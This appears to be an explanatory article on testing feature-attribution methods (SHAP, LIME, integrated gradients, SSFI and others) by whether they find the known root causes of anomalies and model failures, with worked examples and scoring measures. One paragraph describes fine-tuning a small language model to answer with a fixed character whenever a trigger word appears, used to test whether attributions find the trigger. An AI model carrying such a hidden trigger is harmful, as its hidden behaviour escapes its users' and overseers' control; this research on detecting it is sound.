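# Testing feature-importance methods by whether they find the causes of anomalies and machine-learning failures

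## Feature attributions, anomalies and root causes

A machine-learning model takes in measured quantities, called features, and returns a number, such as the probability that a patient has influenza or a score for how unusual a minute of network traffic looks. Feature attribution methods explain a single output by scoring how much each feature contributed to it. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani note in *XION* (2026), a paper on detecting network attacks, that some researchers go further and treat the highest-scoring features as the cause of whatever went wrong. One can test this inference by running a method on an anomaly or model failure whose cause is already known and checking whether that cause ranks near the top.

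### What an attribution measures

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution for a model $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and a second input $x'$, called the baseline. The attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$, relative to $x'$. The definition includes a baseline because people who blame an outcome on something have in mind what would have happened without it. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the baseline provides a value to represent its absence. For photographs this is often a black pixel; for a sensor it might be the average reading during normal running. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, which describes a software library of attribution methods, leave the choice of baseline to the user and warn that the quality of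 several methods depends on it.

An attribution of this sort is local, meaning that it concerns one input and one output. Combining attributions over many examples gives each feature a single global importance score. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a feature can matter a great deal across a dataset and not at all to a particular prediction, or the other way round. Someone tracing a fault has reason to care about the local score, because a pressure gauge that hardly moves all year may have low global importance and still account for a particular alarm.

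The best-known rule for dividing up an output is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the winnings of a cooperative game. Let $N$ be the set of $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in a subset $S$ have their real values and all the others sit at the baseline. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

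The square bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, the change in output when $i$ joins the features already in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when one adds the features in random order, as Sarpong and Commey explain in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). So the Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders.

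Two examples with a baseline of 0 show how Shapley values are calculated. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the point (2, 1), moving $x_1$ from 0 to 2 adds 6 to the output whether or not $x_2$ has already moved, and moving $x_2$ from 0 to 1 always adds 1. The Shapley values are therefore 6 and 1, which sum to the output of 7. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), whichever feature moves first adds 0 and the other then adds 6. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 3. These values alone do not show that moving either feature by itself leaves the output at 0.

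The baseline can completely change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey take the same product at (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), each feature gets one half. With baseline (1, 0), $x_1$ gets zero and $x_2$ gets one, because $x_1$ already has its final value in the baseline. Neither attribution is a mistake, but the choice of baseline can hide a fault. If an engineer takes the baseline from a period when a faulty sensor was already stuck at its present reading, that sensor's contribution will be exactly zero.

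Four methods come up again and again in tests of this kind.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the input with some parts switched off and runs the model on each. It then fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the importance scores.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which computes Shapley values with $v(S)$ set to the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. The baseline is therefore the model's average prediction. Exact computation needs a value for each of the $2^d$ subsets of features, so practical versions sample the subsets. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its coefficient times its distance from its mean, so in a dataset where $x_1$ averages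 2, the 6 in the first example above would become 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, which works for models with a usable gradient. The method averages the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each feature) along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the feature's change from its baseline value. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. Shapley values add up to the same total but can divide it differently. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), with baseline 0, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

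Feature ablation, the simplest of the four methods, replaces one feature with its baseline value, keeps the others fixed, and records how far the output falls. In the product example at (2, 3), each feature scores 6, so the scores add up to 12, twice the output.

### From an alarm to a cause

An anomaly is an observation, or a stretch of a system's behaviour, that departs from normal by some stated measure, which an anomaly detector computes. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes the detector as a function that takes a window of sensor readings and returns a single anomaly score. When the score passes a threshold, the operator gets an alarm.

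Many detectors rely on prediction error. Someone fits a model to data from normal running until it predicts that data well. In use, a large gap between prediction and observation counts as evidence that something has changed. XION, the detector of Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, is a clear example. From harmless network traffic it estimates which features depend directly on which others, fits a regression that predicts each feature from those neighbours, and stores the typical size of the error, $\sigma_i$. When new traffic arrives, feature $i$ receives the score

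$$v_i = \frac{|x_i - \hat{x}_i|}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the predicted value. Sorting the features by $v_i$ already gives a list of suspects, a raw-error ranking, with no attribution method involved.

Such a list can fail to single out a cause even in a tiny system. Suppose a plant has two gauges, one for pump speed and one for flow, and flow is normally twice the speed. The typical error is 0.1 when predicting speed from flow and 0.2 when predicting flow from speed. Now the speed gauge breaks and reads 7 when the true speed is 5, while the flow gauge correctly reads 10. The speed predicted from the flow is 5, an error of 2, which is 20 times the typical error. The flow predicted from the speed is 14, an error of 4, which is also 20 times the typical error. Both gauges therefore score 20, and the detector shows that the relationship between them broke but not which gauge is faulty.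 Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani present XION as a way to show which dependencies broke, and make no causal claims for it.

In larger systems, faults also spread. Suppose a clogged filter reduces the flow into a tank, and over the next hour the tank level falls far below anything in the normal data. The filter is the root cause, meaning the variable, component or defect whose disturbance produced the anomaly and whose repair would have prevented it. The tank level is a symptom, a variable that looks abnormal only because something upstream of it went wrong. A symptom can easily deviate more than its cause does. Mishra and colleagues describe a "symptom-as-cause" trap for methods that rank variables by how strongly they deviate, and they count SHAP among those methods.

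Applying an attribution method to the detector does not by itself solve this problem. The method explains the anomaly score, and the low tank level did raise that score. An attribution that ranks the tank first describes the detector correctly, but it sends the maintenance crew to the wrong end of the pipe. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes such a procedure. It replaces one sensor's recent history with that sensor's median from the training data, recomputes the anomaly score, and treats a large drop as a sign of the root cause. The paper cautions that these scores describe the detector's response and are not guaranteed to correspond to physical interventions. Variants of the Shapley value that use causal knowledge try to narrow the gap between explaining the detector's score and finding the physical cause.

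People who ask "what caused this?" may be looking for different things. They may want to know which inputs drove a model's output, a fact about the model that attribution methods compute or approximate. They may want to know where in the outside world the disturbance began, such as in the filter or a hijacked computer. That part of the world may not be among the features, and then a ranking of features can at best include one close to it. Or they may be looking for a defect in the machine-learning pipeline or the model itself, such as wrong labels, a changed unit of measurement, or a column that gives away the answer.

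Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis, in both the training and validation data. An attribution for a model trained on such data would correctly list the identification number, since the model relies on it. But the number doesn't cause the illness, and the defect lies in how somebody assembled the dataset. The attribution is a strong hint, but a person has to know what an identification number is to infer the defect from it.

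This is also why a test against a known root cause (a localization test) differs from a faithfulness test, which checks whether the scores correctly describe the model's computation.

### Single Sample Feature Importance

In *Single Sample Feature Importance*, Gatto, Lanka and colleagues (2019) raised the root-cause question about their own method, SSFI, but did not answer it. SSFI works on random forests, which are collections of decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. Each node of a tree compares one feature with a split value to decide whether to go left or right, and the forest combines the trees' predictions. The standard importance measure for forests adds up how much each feature's splits help to separate the classes over the whole training set. That measure is global, and Gatto and colleagues wanted one for a single patient or a single measurement.

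They follow the sample down each tree and score every node that it passes:

$$I = \frac{|s - f|}{1 + \alpha^{-d}},$$

where $s$ is the node's split value, $f$ is the sample's value for the feature in question, $d$ is the depth of the node, and $\alpha$ is a tuning constant that they set to 0.9. A feature's importance is the sum of its node scores along the prediction paths of all the trees. The numerator rewards features on which the sample lies far from the dividing line. The denominator favours early decisions: the gap counts with a weight of 0.5 at the root (depth 0), about 0.37 at depth 5 and about 0.26 at depth 10. A sample with the value 0.9 at a root node that splits at 0.4 thus adds 0.25 to its feature's total.

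The formula does not include the forest's output, so a node can score highly even if both of its branches lead to the same prediction. It also has no baseline value, and the scores do not sum to any specific quantity. SSFI is a plausible rule of thumb for which features influenced a decision, but it does not measure each feature's share of the output as Shapley values do.

To test it, Gatto and colleagues held out one sample at a time, picked that sample's top three features, and had a model predict its label from those three alone. They compared this choice with the top three features from LIME, the top three by the forest's ordinary global importance (the same three for every sample), and three picked at random. They measured R², the share of variation in the true labels that the predictions account for, and averaged it over 50 runs. The wine data contain 178 samples with 13 features.

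| Source of the three features | Wine, forest | Wine, linear model | Breast cancer, forest | Breast cancer, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSFI | 92.0% | 80.6% | 80.1% | 74.6% |
| LIME | 84.8% | 74.5% | 79.7% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary forest importance | 66.9% | 62.6% | 46.6% | 48.9% |
| Random | 57.8% | 52.5% | 39.5% | 53.2% |

Choosing features separately for each sample clearly helped. SSFI's lead over LIME is less certain, because it nearly disappeared on the breast-cancer data. There is also reason to expect SSFI to do well on this particular test, since its score grows with the sample's distance from the split value. It therefore tends to pick features that put the sample clearly on one side of the split, which make the sample easy to classify.

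The experiment measures predictive usefulness. Nobody had disturbed the wines, so there was no root cause to find. A feature can be an excellent predictor without being a cause, and in the plant with the clogged filter, the tank level might well predict the alarm better than any reading near the filter. Gatto and colleagues concede that one generally cannot know the true importances for a single sample, and they offer the experiment as a substitute. In their discussion, they ask whether SSFI could be validated by how well it identifies the root cause of anomalies, and leave that to future work.

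Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2020), in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI*, came closer to such a test. They used the isolation forest, a detector that splits the data at random until each point stands alone; unusual points need fewer splits. They built data with two meaningful features and four of pure noise, and made 300 outliers by moving points far out along the first meaningful feature, the second, or both. Both their method and SHAP ranked the right feature first for every detected outlier that lay along only one feature. The test was easy, though, because the noise features had no connection to the meaningful ones. A disturbance could not spread, so there were no symptoms to confuse with the cause.

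In their other test, Carletti and colleagues used real glass samples, with window glass as normal and headlamp glass as the anomaly. Manufacturers add barium to headlamps for heat resistance and use aluminium as a reflective coating, so the researchers expected those two elements to rank highest. Their method ranked both at the top for most samples, while SHAP usually ranked barium first and magnesium second. The magnesium result is hard to count as an error, because knowing that barium and aluminium matter does not rule out a third element. Barium also helps to tell headlamp glass from window glass, but the headlamp glass was not defective, so the methods had no fault to explain.

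## How finding a cause differs from explaining a model

Mishra and colleagues aim for explanations that are faithful to the anomaly detector, but they grade the explanations by how many of the labelled root-cause sensors rank near the top. A method can explain the detector faithfully without ranking those sensors highly, and vice versa.

### Testing faithfulness

It is hard to test directly whether an attribution correctly describes a large trained model's computation, because nobody knows the correct scores. Researchers instead use indirect checks, or small models that they understand completely.

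One indirect check of an attribution is to delete the highest-scoring features and see how far the output falls. In the earlier example, $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at (2, 1), the Shapley values are 6 and 1. Resetting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output from 7 to 1, while resetting $x_2$ lowers it only to 6, so the scores match both drops. An attribution that ranked $x_2$ first would fail the check. For photographs, Sarpong and Commey describe deleting pixels in order of their scores and plotting the output after each step. The output should fall quickly if the attribution is good.

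Deleting features creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. A network may change its prediction because a photograph has a grey hole in it, regardless of what the hole covers. To address this problem, Hooker and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey discuss, delete the top-scoring features from all the data, train a new model, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions.

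Retraining the model after removing features avoids testing it on unfamiliar inputs, but the new model can rely on substitutes for what was removed. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tested five attribution methods this way on Adult Income, a public dataset with records of about 45,000 people. The model's accuracy was 81.5% with all features. After Katakam replaced the top 5–10% of features with their averages and retrained, accuracy rose slightly for four of the five methods, to about 82%. Katakam attributes this to correlated features. If two columns carry the same information and the original model used only one, removing that column doesn't reduce the new model's accuracy, so even a perfectly faithful attribution scores poorly.

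Another check, from Adebayo and colleagues and also covered in Sarpong and Commey's survey, replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and computes the attribution again. If the attribution hardly changes, it can't be describing anything the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues also train a model on shuffled labels and see whether its attributions differ from those of the original model. Guided backpropagation, a way of drawing heatmaps from a network's gradients, failed both checks. Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that returned arbitrary numbers computed from the weights would pass both and explain nothing.

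### Models with known reasoning

The alternative is to start from a model whose workings are already known. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network does one simple thing, such as adding up weighted inputs or letting one input cancel another, and pair each network with artificial data. For most of the networks, they calculate a true attribution by resetting features to a baseline, usually zero, and recording the change in output. A method's error is the average squared difference between its scores and the true ones.

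On the weighted sum, six of the seven methods had no error to three decimal places, and the seventh, a version of LIME, had an error of 0.005. Cancellation, where one feature cancels the effect of another, was harder. Suppose a model lowers a patient's predicted risk by 2 points for a normal temperature reading, but ignores the reading if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. For a patient who has taken the drug, the benchmark's true scores are −2 for the temperature and +2 for the drug. Integrated gradients can give both features zero, because the cancellation in the hand-built network holds the gradient at zero. The Shapley value gives −1 and +1, which is closer. Integrated gradients also had the larger error in the experiment, at 0.175 compared with 0.055 for sampled Shapley values.

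But −1 and +1 aren't obviously wrong. The benchmark's scores are based on the temperature moving first and the drug then cancelling it, whereas the Shapley value averages over both orders. Some of the errors in XAI-Units are therefore disagreements about how to divide credit rather than about what the network computes.

Other errors are mistakes in the software. One of the networks has inputs that add the same amount to every class's score and so can't affect the class probabilities. DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks, should give those inputs attributions of zero. The version in the Captum library gave them large attributions, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that the library applied a normalization step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to zero. Someone using that version of DeepLIFT to look for a fault could have been misled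 by the bug.

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to reply with a particular Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "bumfuzzle". They scored each method by how much of its positive attribution fell on that word. Feature ablation scored 1.00, sampled Shapley values 0.67, LIME 0.37 and integrated gradients 0.04. They blame the last result on the straight-line path that integrated gradients follows, since there is nothing halfway between two words. On a second, less aggressively trained version of the model, no method scored above 0.08, though the ranking was the same. The input that a model relies on and the cause of a fault don't usually match so closely. In this experiment the trigger word is both, so a single score tests both faithfulness and fault-finding.

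For a different kind of benchmark, Katakam wrote rules that assign examples to one of three classes, then trained an ordinary network on data generated with them. The data had 20 features, of which 14 or 15 were noise. The true attributions come from the rule. One of his measures is the share of attribution assigned to the noise features, where lower is better. With a linear rule, SHAP assigned them 16% and LIME 17%. With a rule based on products of features, SHAP assigned them 50% and LIME 63%. These shares are not far below the 70% they would get if every feature had the same score.

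Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, did best on this measure, with 7% and 40%. It multiplies the gradient at the input by a matrix that summarizes the model's gradients over the whole training set. This amplifies the directions in which the output often varies and removes those in which it rarely does. The method then multiplies each feature's filtered gradient by the feature's distance from its training average. The filter removes noise, but it could also make faults harder to trace, because a gauge that barely affected the model's output during training might score near zero even when it explains an alarm.

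Katakam's network must also have learned something besides his rule, because he added random noise when assigning the labels and the network still reached 100% accuracy on its training data. A score on a noise feature may therefore describe the network correctly. Katakam accepts this for examples that the network gets wrong, and he leaves them out of the scoring because the rule no longer describes what the network did. This is sensible for a faithfulness test, but it excludes every failure of the model, about 16% of the test examples under the product rule, which are the ones that somebody debugging the network would want to understand.

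### A faithful attribution that misses the cause

In a localization test, by contrast, all that counts is where the known root cause lands in the ranking. (Image researchers also use "localization" for the overlap between a heatmap and a box that a person has drawn around an object. That measures agreement with the person, who may have no idea what the model relied on.)

*Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021), a post on Google's cloud blog, gives a small example in which a faithful attribution would fail such a test. There are two features, each 0 or 1, and the correct answer is $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The model ignores $x_2$ and outputs $x_1$. Its training data are an equal mix of (1, 0) and (0, 0). In use, it receives an equal mix of (1, 1) and (0, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are as follows.

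| Data | $(x_1, x_2)$ | Correct answer | Model's output | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Training | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In use | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In use | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. Only $x_2$ has changed, and its attribution is zero throughout. That attribution is correct, because the model doesn't use $x_2$. Comparing attributions over time doesn't help either, since the average attribution of $x_1$ is 0.5 in both periods. A much simpler check of the feature values would catch the problem immediately, because $x_2$ used to be 0 in every example and is now always 1. Taly and Sato recommend monitoring the distributions of the features alongside their attributions.

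The example works only if $x_2$ really changes. If a sensor had merely stuck at 1 while the true value stayed at 0, the correct answers would still equal $x_1$ and the model would still get them right. The model fails because $x_2$ changed and the model had never learned to account for it, since $x_2$ never varied in training. Returning $x_2$ to 0 or retraining on data that include both values would restore the accuracy, but an explanation of the model's output would not identify either repair.

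One could reasonably explain the model's error instead. In this example the model is wrong exactly when $x_2$ is 1, so the error equals $x_2$, and an attribution of the error would give $x_2$ all the credit. But computing the error requires the correct answers for the new data. Taly and Sato note that in fraud detection or lending these can take weeks or months to arrive, which is why people monitor attributions.

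### A crude score that finds it

The opposite case is at least as important in practice. A method can find a fault even if its scores are otherwise badly wrong, because it only has to rank the right feature near the top.

Suppose the true contributions of features A, B and C are 10, 4 and 2. A crude method halves the first, doubles the second and triples the third, so it reports 5, 8 and 6. This describes the model poorly because it ranks the most important feature, A, last. Now a fault in C raises its true contribution from 2 to 6, and the method reports 5, 8 and 18. An engineer who ranks the features by how much their scores changed would put C first, with a change of 12. The scores for A and B don't change, because their true contributions and the method's distortions are the same before and after the fault.

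Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues (2024), in *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI*, use a comparison of this kind to look for corrupted features in advertising models at Meta. They want to identify the features behind a prediction anomaly, and they state that the accuracy of the local importance scores is not their "primary objective". They therefore give each feature one fixed baseline value and use it both before and during the anomaly. A baseline computed from recent data would drift with the seasons, and the drift could make an uncorrupted feature look like the cause.

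The trick fails when the distortion changes between the two periods, or when the fault also disturbs features downstream and their scores jump too. Even where it works, success is only weak evidence that the scores describe the model accurately. That may not matter to an engineer who just needs to find the broken data pipeline, but a bank that has to tell a customer why its model refused a loan needs the scores themselves to be right.

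### What a localization test has to include

Testing whether an attribution method finds causes requires knowing the cause independently of the method. If an engineer follows an attribution to an odd-looking feature and then declares that feature the cause, the method will look successful without having been tested. The surest way to know the cause is to create the fault. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) used recordings from two water systems whose operators had deliberately manipulated sensors and actuators (the valves, pumps and other parts that carry out commands). The recordings come with the start, end and location of each attack.

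The experimenters also need to settle the list of candidate causes in advance. Finding one faulty sensor among 51 is much easier than finding the right sensor at the right minute. When one cause affects several features, such as a broken data pipeline that feeds twenty columns, finding any one of them may be enough. Fung and colleagues treat each manipulated component as a separate case, which turns 47 attacks into 67 manipulations. A method that found one component in every attack would score below 100%, even if an operator needed only one.

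The test also needs a score for the ranking and baseline methods that take little computation. The minimum baseline is a random order. For anomaly detectors that work by prediction error, ranking features by their raw error takes no extra computation. Vishnampet and colleagues compare their method with one that ranks features by how much the strength of their correlation with the model's prediction changes from before the anomaly to during it. This baseline runs on data that the company has already logged. Their own method needs roughly 20 million runs of the model for about 1,000 features and 10,000 examples from each period. There's little reason to use a method that needs so much more computation unless it finds causes that the baseline misses.

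A test should include cases with no fault. Every ranking has a top entry, so a method that always reports the top-ranked feature as the cause will report one even when nothing is wrong. In Taly and Sato's example, if every input in use is (1, 0), the average score of $x_1$ doubles from 0.5 to 1, yet the model is still right every time. Experimenters often skip such cases. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) leaves false alarms out of its scoring and counts only correctly detected attacks. This gives a cleaner comparison between attribution methods, but an operator also has to deal with false alarms and doesn't know beforehand which alarms are false.

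A test should also include failures whose causes lie outside the list of features. Vishnampet and colleagues mention changes in user behaviour, infrastructure problems and faults in the model itself as possible reasons for a degraded prediction. If the servers are at fault, a method that ranks 1,000 features will still produce a top 30, but none of them will be the cause. A method that can't return "none of these" will get every such case wrong, and a test that uses only corrupted features won't reveal this.

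Then someone should repair the named cause in the system itself and see whether the failure goes away. In the plant with the clogged filter, replacing the tank-level reading with a normal value might well silence the alarm, but the filter would still be clogged. Cleaning the filter restores the flow and then the level. Even this check can mislead when two faults are present and either is enough to set off the alarm, because the alarm stays on after only one is repaired. In a simulator or a data pipeline, experimenters can undo the faults one at a time and in combination, but for an old incident in a real plant, they may have only the maintenance log.

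### Scoring the ranking

The simplest measure is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the root cause is among the k highest-ranked features. *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) reports it for artificial anomalies in a thyroid dataset, each with one anomalous feature. With one detector, seven attribution methods ranked the right feature first in 31% to 86% of cases. Integrated gradients did so in 65% of cases with that detector, but in only 4% with a different detector on the same dataset. The score depends on both the method and the detector, so a result for one combination may not hold for another.

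When several features are at fault, recall at K measures the share of them that appear in the top K. Mishra and colleagues average it over all anomalous windows and report it for K = 3, 5 and 10, reasoning that operators look only at the first few features. Vishnampet and colleagues add at-least-one recall, the share of cases in which the top K contains at least one faulty feature. They reason that features that break together usually have a common cause, so one of them is enough to lead an engineer to it. If two of three faulty features are in the top K, recall is 67%, but the case counts as a full success under at-least-one recall.

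At-least-one recall is also easier to satisfy by luck. Let there be $d$ features, of which $m$ are faulty, and shuffle them at random. Each faulty feature has a probability of $K/d$ of landing in the top K, and this is the chance level for recall. The probability that at least one of them lands there is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{d-m}{K}}{\binom{d}{K}} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{K}{d}\right)^m.$$

With 1,000 features, K = 30 and three faulty features, a random ranking gives an average recall of 3%. Each faulty feature is left out of the top 30 with probability 0.97, and all three are left out with probability of about 0.97³ = 0.913, so at-least-one recall is about 9%. With ten faulty features, at-least-one recall rises to about 26%, while average recall is still 3%. A report that gives only at-least-one recall should therefore include the number of faulty features in each case.

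AvgRank is the root cause's position in the ranking divided by the number of features, $d$, averaged over the cases. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* gives the example of 0.2, which means the manipulated feature is on average in the top 20%. A perfect method scores $1/d$, which is close to 0 when there are many features. Random order gives $(d+1)/(2d)$, or about 0.5.

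| Measure | What it reports | Chance level | Chance with d = 1,000, K = 30, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k accuracy (one cause per case) | Share of cases with the cause in the top k | k/d | 3%, with one cause and k = 30 |
| Recall at K | Average share of the faulty features in the top K | K/d | 3% |
| At-least-one recall | Share of cases with any faulty feature in the top K | About 1 − (1 − K/d)^m | About 9% |
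| AvgRank | Average position of the cause, divided by d | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

Two methods with the same AvgRank can differ greatly in how useful they are to an operator. In a plant with 51 sensors and ten faults, one method might rank the faulty sensor first nine times and last once, while another ranks it sixth every time. Both would have an AvgRank of 0.118, but an operator with time to check only five sensors for each fault would find nine of the ten faults with the first method and none with the second. The usefulness of a given AvgRank also depends on the number of features. An AvgRank of 0.1 means about fifth place among 51 sensors but hundredth among 1,000 features, which is further down than most people will read.

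None of these measures accounts for how strongly a method favours the true cause, but Mishra and colleagues propose one that does. They divide each sensor's attribution by the total, ignoring signs, and add up the shares of the true causes, provided those causes are in the top K. If there is one true cause and it receives 40% of the total attribution, the method scores 0.4. They also divide by the number of true causes, which lowers the score of a method that makes no mistakes when there is more than one cause. If two sensors are at fault and a method gives each of them half of the attribution, it scores (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. This makes averages hard to compare between datasets that differ in the number of causes per anomaly.

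Mishra and colleagues also consider timing, because a correct ranking is of little use if it arrives after the tank has overflowed. They measure how early a true cause first enters the top K and what fraction of the anomaly it spends there, then take the harmonic mean of the two scores. If an anomaly lasts 100 minutes, and the cause enters the top K after 20 minutes and spends 60 minutes there in total, the scores are 0.8 for earliness and 0.6 for persistence, with a harmonic mean of 0.69. Earliness alone would be a very lenient measure. If a method ranked 50 sensors at random every minute in the same anomaly, the cause would typically enter the top five within about ten minutes, for an earliness of roughly 0.9. But it would be in the top five only 10% of the time, so the harmonic mean would be about 0.18.

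### From proxy to real task

Even a perfect score on these measures does not by itself show that a method helps anybody. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of explanations by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do the actual job, or part of it, and researchers measure whether the explanation improves their work, for example by helping them identify errors more reliably. A human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, which laypeople can often do. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure as a proxy for explanation quality.

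Measuring top-k accuracy on recorded faults is a functionally grounded evaluation, as are all the faithfulness tests described above. A localization test is the better proxy for fault-finding because it at least scores the answer an engineer wants. Still, someone has to show that higher top-k accuracy leads to faster or more reliable repairs. Doshi-Velez and Kim list how to choose proxies for real applications as an open problem, and suggest using functional measures mainly for types of model that people have already evaluated.

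How good the proxy is probably depends on what the features represent. Fung and colleagues point out that each feature in an industrial plant corresponds to a physical component, so an operator can go and inspect whatever ranks highest. Network intrusion detectors often use features that engineers have computed from the raw traffic, and an operator may need help interpreting even a correct ranking. For evaluations with real users, Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations written by people, which is more demanding than a comparison with random order or raw error. In a water plant, that would mean comparing the ranking with an experienced colleague's note about where to look first.

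## What theory says attributions can locate

Some localization failures have nothing to do with how well an attribution method works, and one can find them with pencil and paper. Take a system of two quantities in which $x_1$ drives $x_2$:

$$x_1 = N_1, \qquad x_2 = 2x_1 + N_2.$$

The noise terms $N_1$ and $N_2$ represent everything outside the system that affects each quantity, and both stay near 0 during normal operation. An anomaly detector monitors only $x_2$, so its score is $f = x_2$.

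If a disturbance sets $N_1$ to 5 while $N_2$ is 0, then $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 10$. If it sets $N_2$ to 10 while $N_1$ is 0, then $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2$ is again 10. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients, Shapley values and feature ablation all give 10 to $x_2$ and 0 to $x_1$ in both cases. These attributions describe $f$ accurately, since $f$ doesn't use $x_1$, but an engineer who follows them will look at $x_2$ even when the fault is at $x_1$. Writing the score as $f = 2N_1 + N_2$ and attributing it to the noise terms avoids this problem, because the whole 10 then goes to whichever noise term was disturbed.

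If the two disturbances are equally common, a method that always ranks $x_2$ first has a top-1 accuracy of 50%. On a test with only $N_2$ disturbances, the same method would score 100%. A localization score therefore depends on whether the experimenters disturbed the variables that the model reads or variables upstream of them.

### Two meanings of a missing feature

SHAP sets $v(S)$ to the model's expected output given only the features in $S$, where "given" can be read in two ways. The interventional version fills in the missing features with draws from normal data, regardless of the known features' values, while the conditional version draws only from cases in which the known features have their present values. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, point out that Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP conditionally, but that the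 most common implementation uses the interventional version because it is more convenient.

This choice changes the attributions in the chain. When $N_1 = 5$, the expected value of $x_2$ given $x_1 = 5$ is 10, so $v(\{x_1\})$ is 10 under the conditional version. Either variable alone then predicts the full score, so the Shapley value splits the score equally between them.

| Attribution | Scores when $N_1 = 5$ | Scores when $N_2 = 10$ |
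|---|---|---|
| Interventional, to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Conditional, to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 5 and 5 | 0 and 10 |
| To the noise terms $N_1$ and $N_2$ | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 |

The conditional version does distinguish the two disturbances, but only by giving credit to a feature that $f$ never uses. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two papers, one by Merrick and Taly and one by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, 2020), which both show that conditional SHAP can give large attributions to completely irrelevant features. This is an error in a faithfulness test but can help in a localization test.

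Conditioning can also hurt. Suppose the detector's output is $f = x_1$ instead, and again $N_1 = 5$. If both noise terms have a variance of 1, the expected value of $x_1$ given $x_2 = 10$ is 4. The conditional Shapley values are then 3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, even though $x_2$ is only a symptom. Conditional expectations reflect correlation, which is the same in both directions, so they can't show which variable drives the other.

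### Attributing an outlier to noise terms

Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, developed attribution to noise terms into a general method. The user supplies a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects. The user then fits a function for each variable to data from normal running:

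$$x_j = f_j(\text{parents of } x_j,\; N_j),$$

where the parents are the variables with arrows into $x_j$. When an outlier appears, one works backwards from the observed values to the noise terms. In the chain this takes one subtraction, $N_2 = x_2 - 2x_1$.

The next step is to measure how extreme the target variable's value $x_n$ is:

$$S(x_n) = -\log P\{\tau(X_n) \ge \tau(x_n)\}.$$

Here $\tau$ is any ordinary measure of how extreme a value is, such as its distance from the mean, and the probability is for normal operation. With natural logarithms, a value scores 6.9 if normal operation would produce one at least as extreme once in 1,000 times, and 13.8 if it would do so once in a million times.

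Budhathoki and colleagues then ask whether the value would still have been an outlier if some of the noise terms had been normal. They replace the noise terms in a set $I$ with random draws from their normal distributions and keep the others at their recovered values. Let $P_I$ be the probability that the target is then at least as extreme as the value observed. If the terms in $I$ are already random, the contribution of $N_j$ is

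$$\log \frac{P_I}{P_{I \cup \{j\}}},$$

which is large when making $N_j$ normal would make the outlier much less likely. Because this number depends on which terms one randomizes first, Budhathoki and colleagues average it over all orders, as in the ordinary Shapley value. The averages add up to $S(x_n)$.

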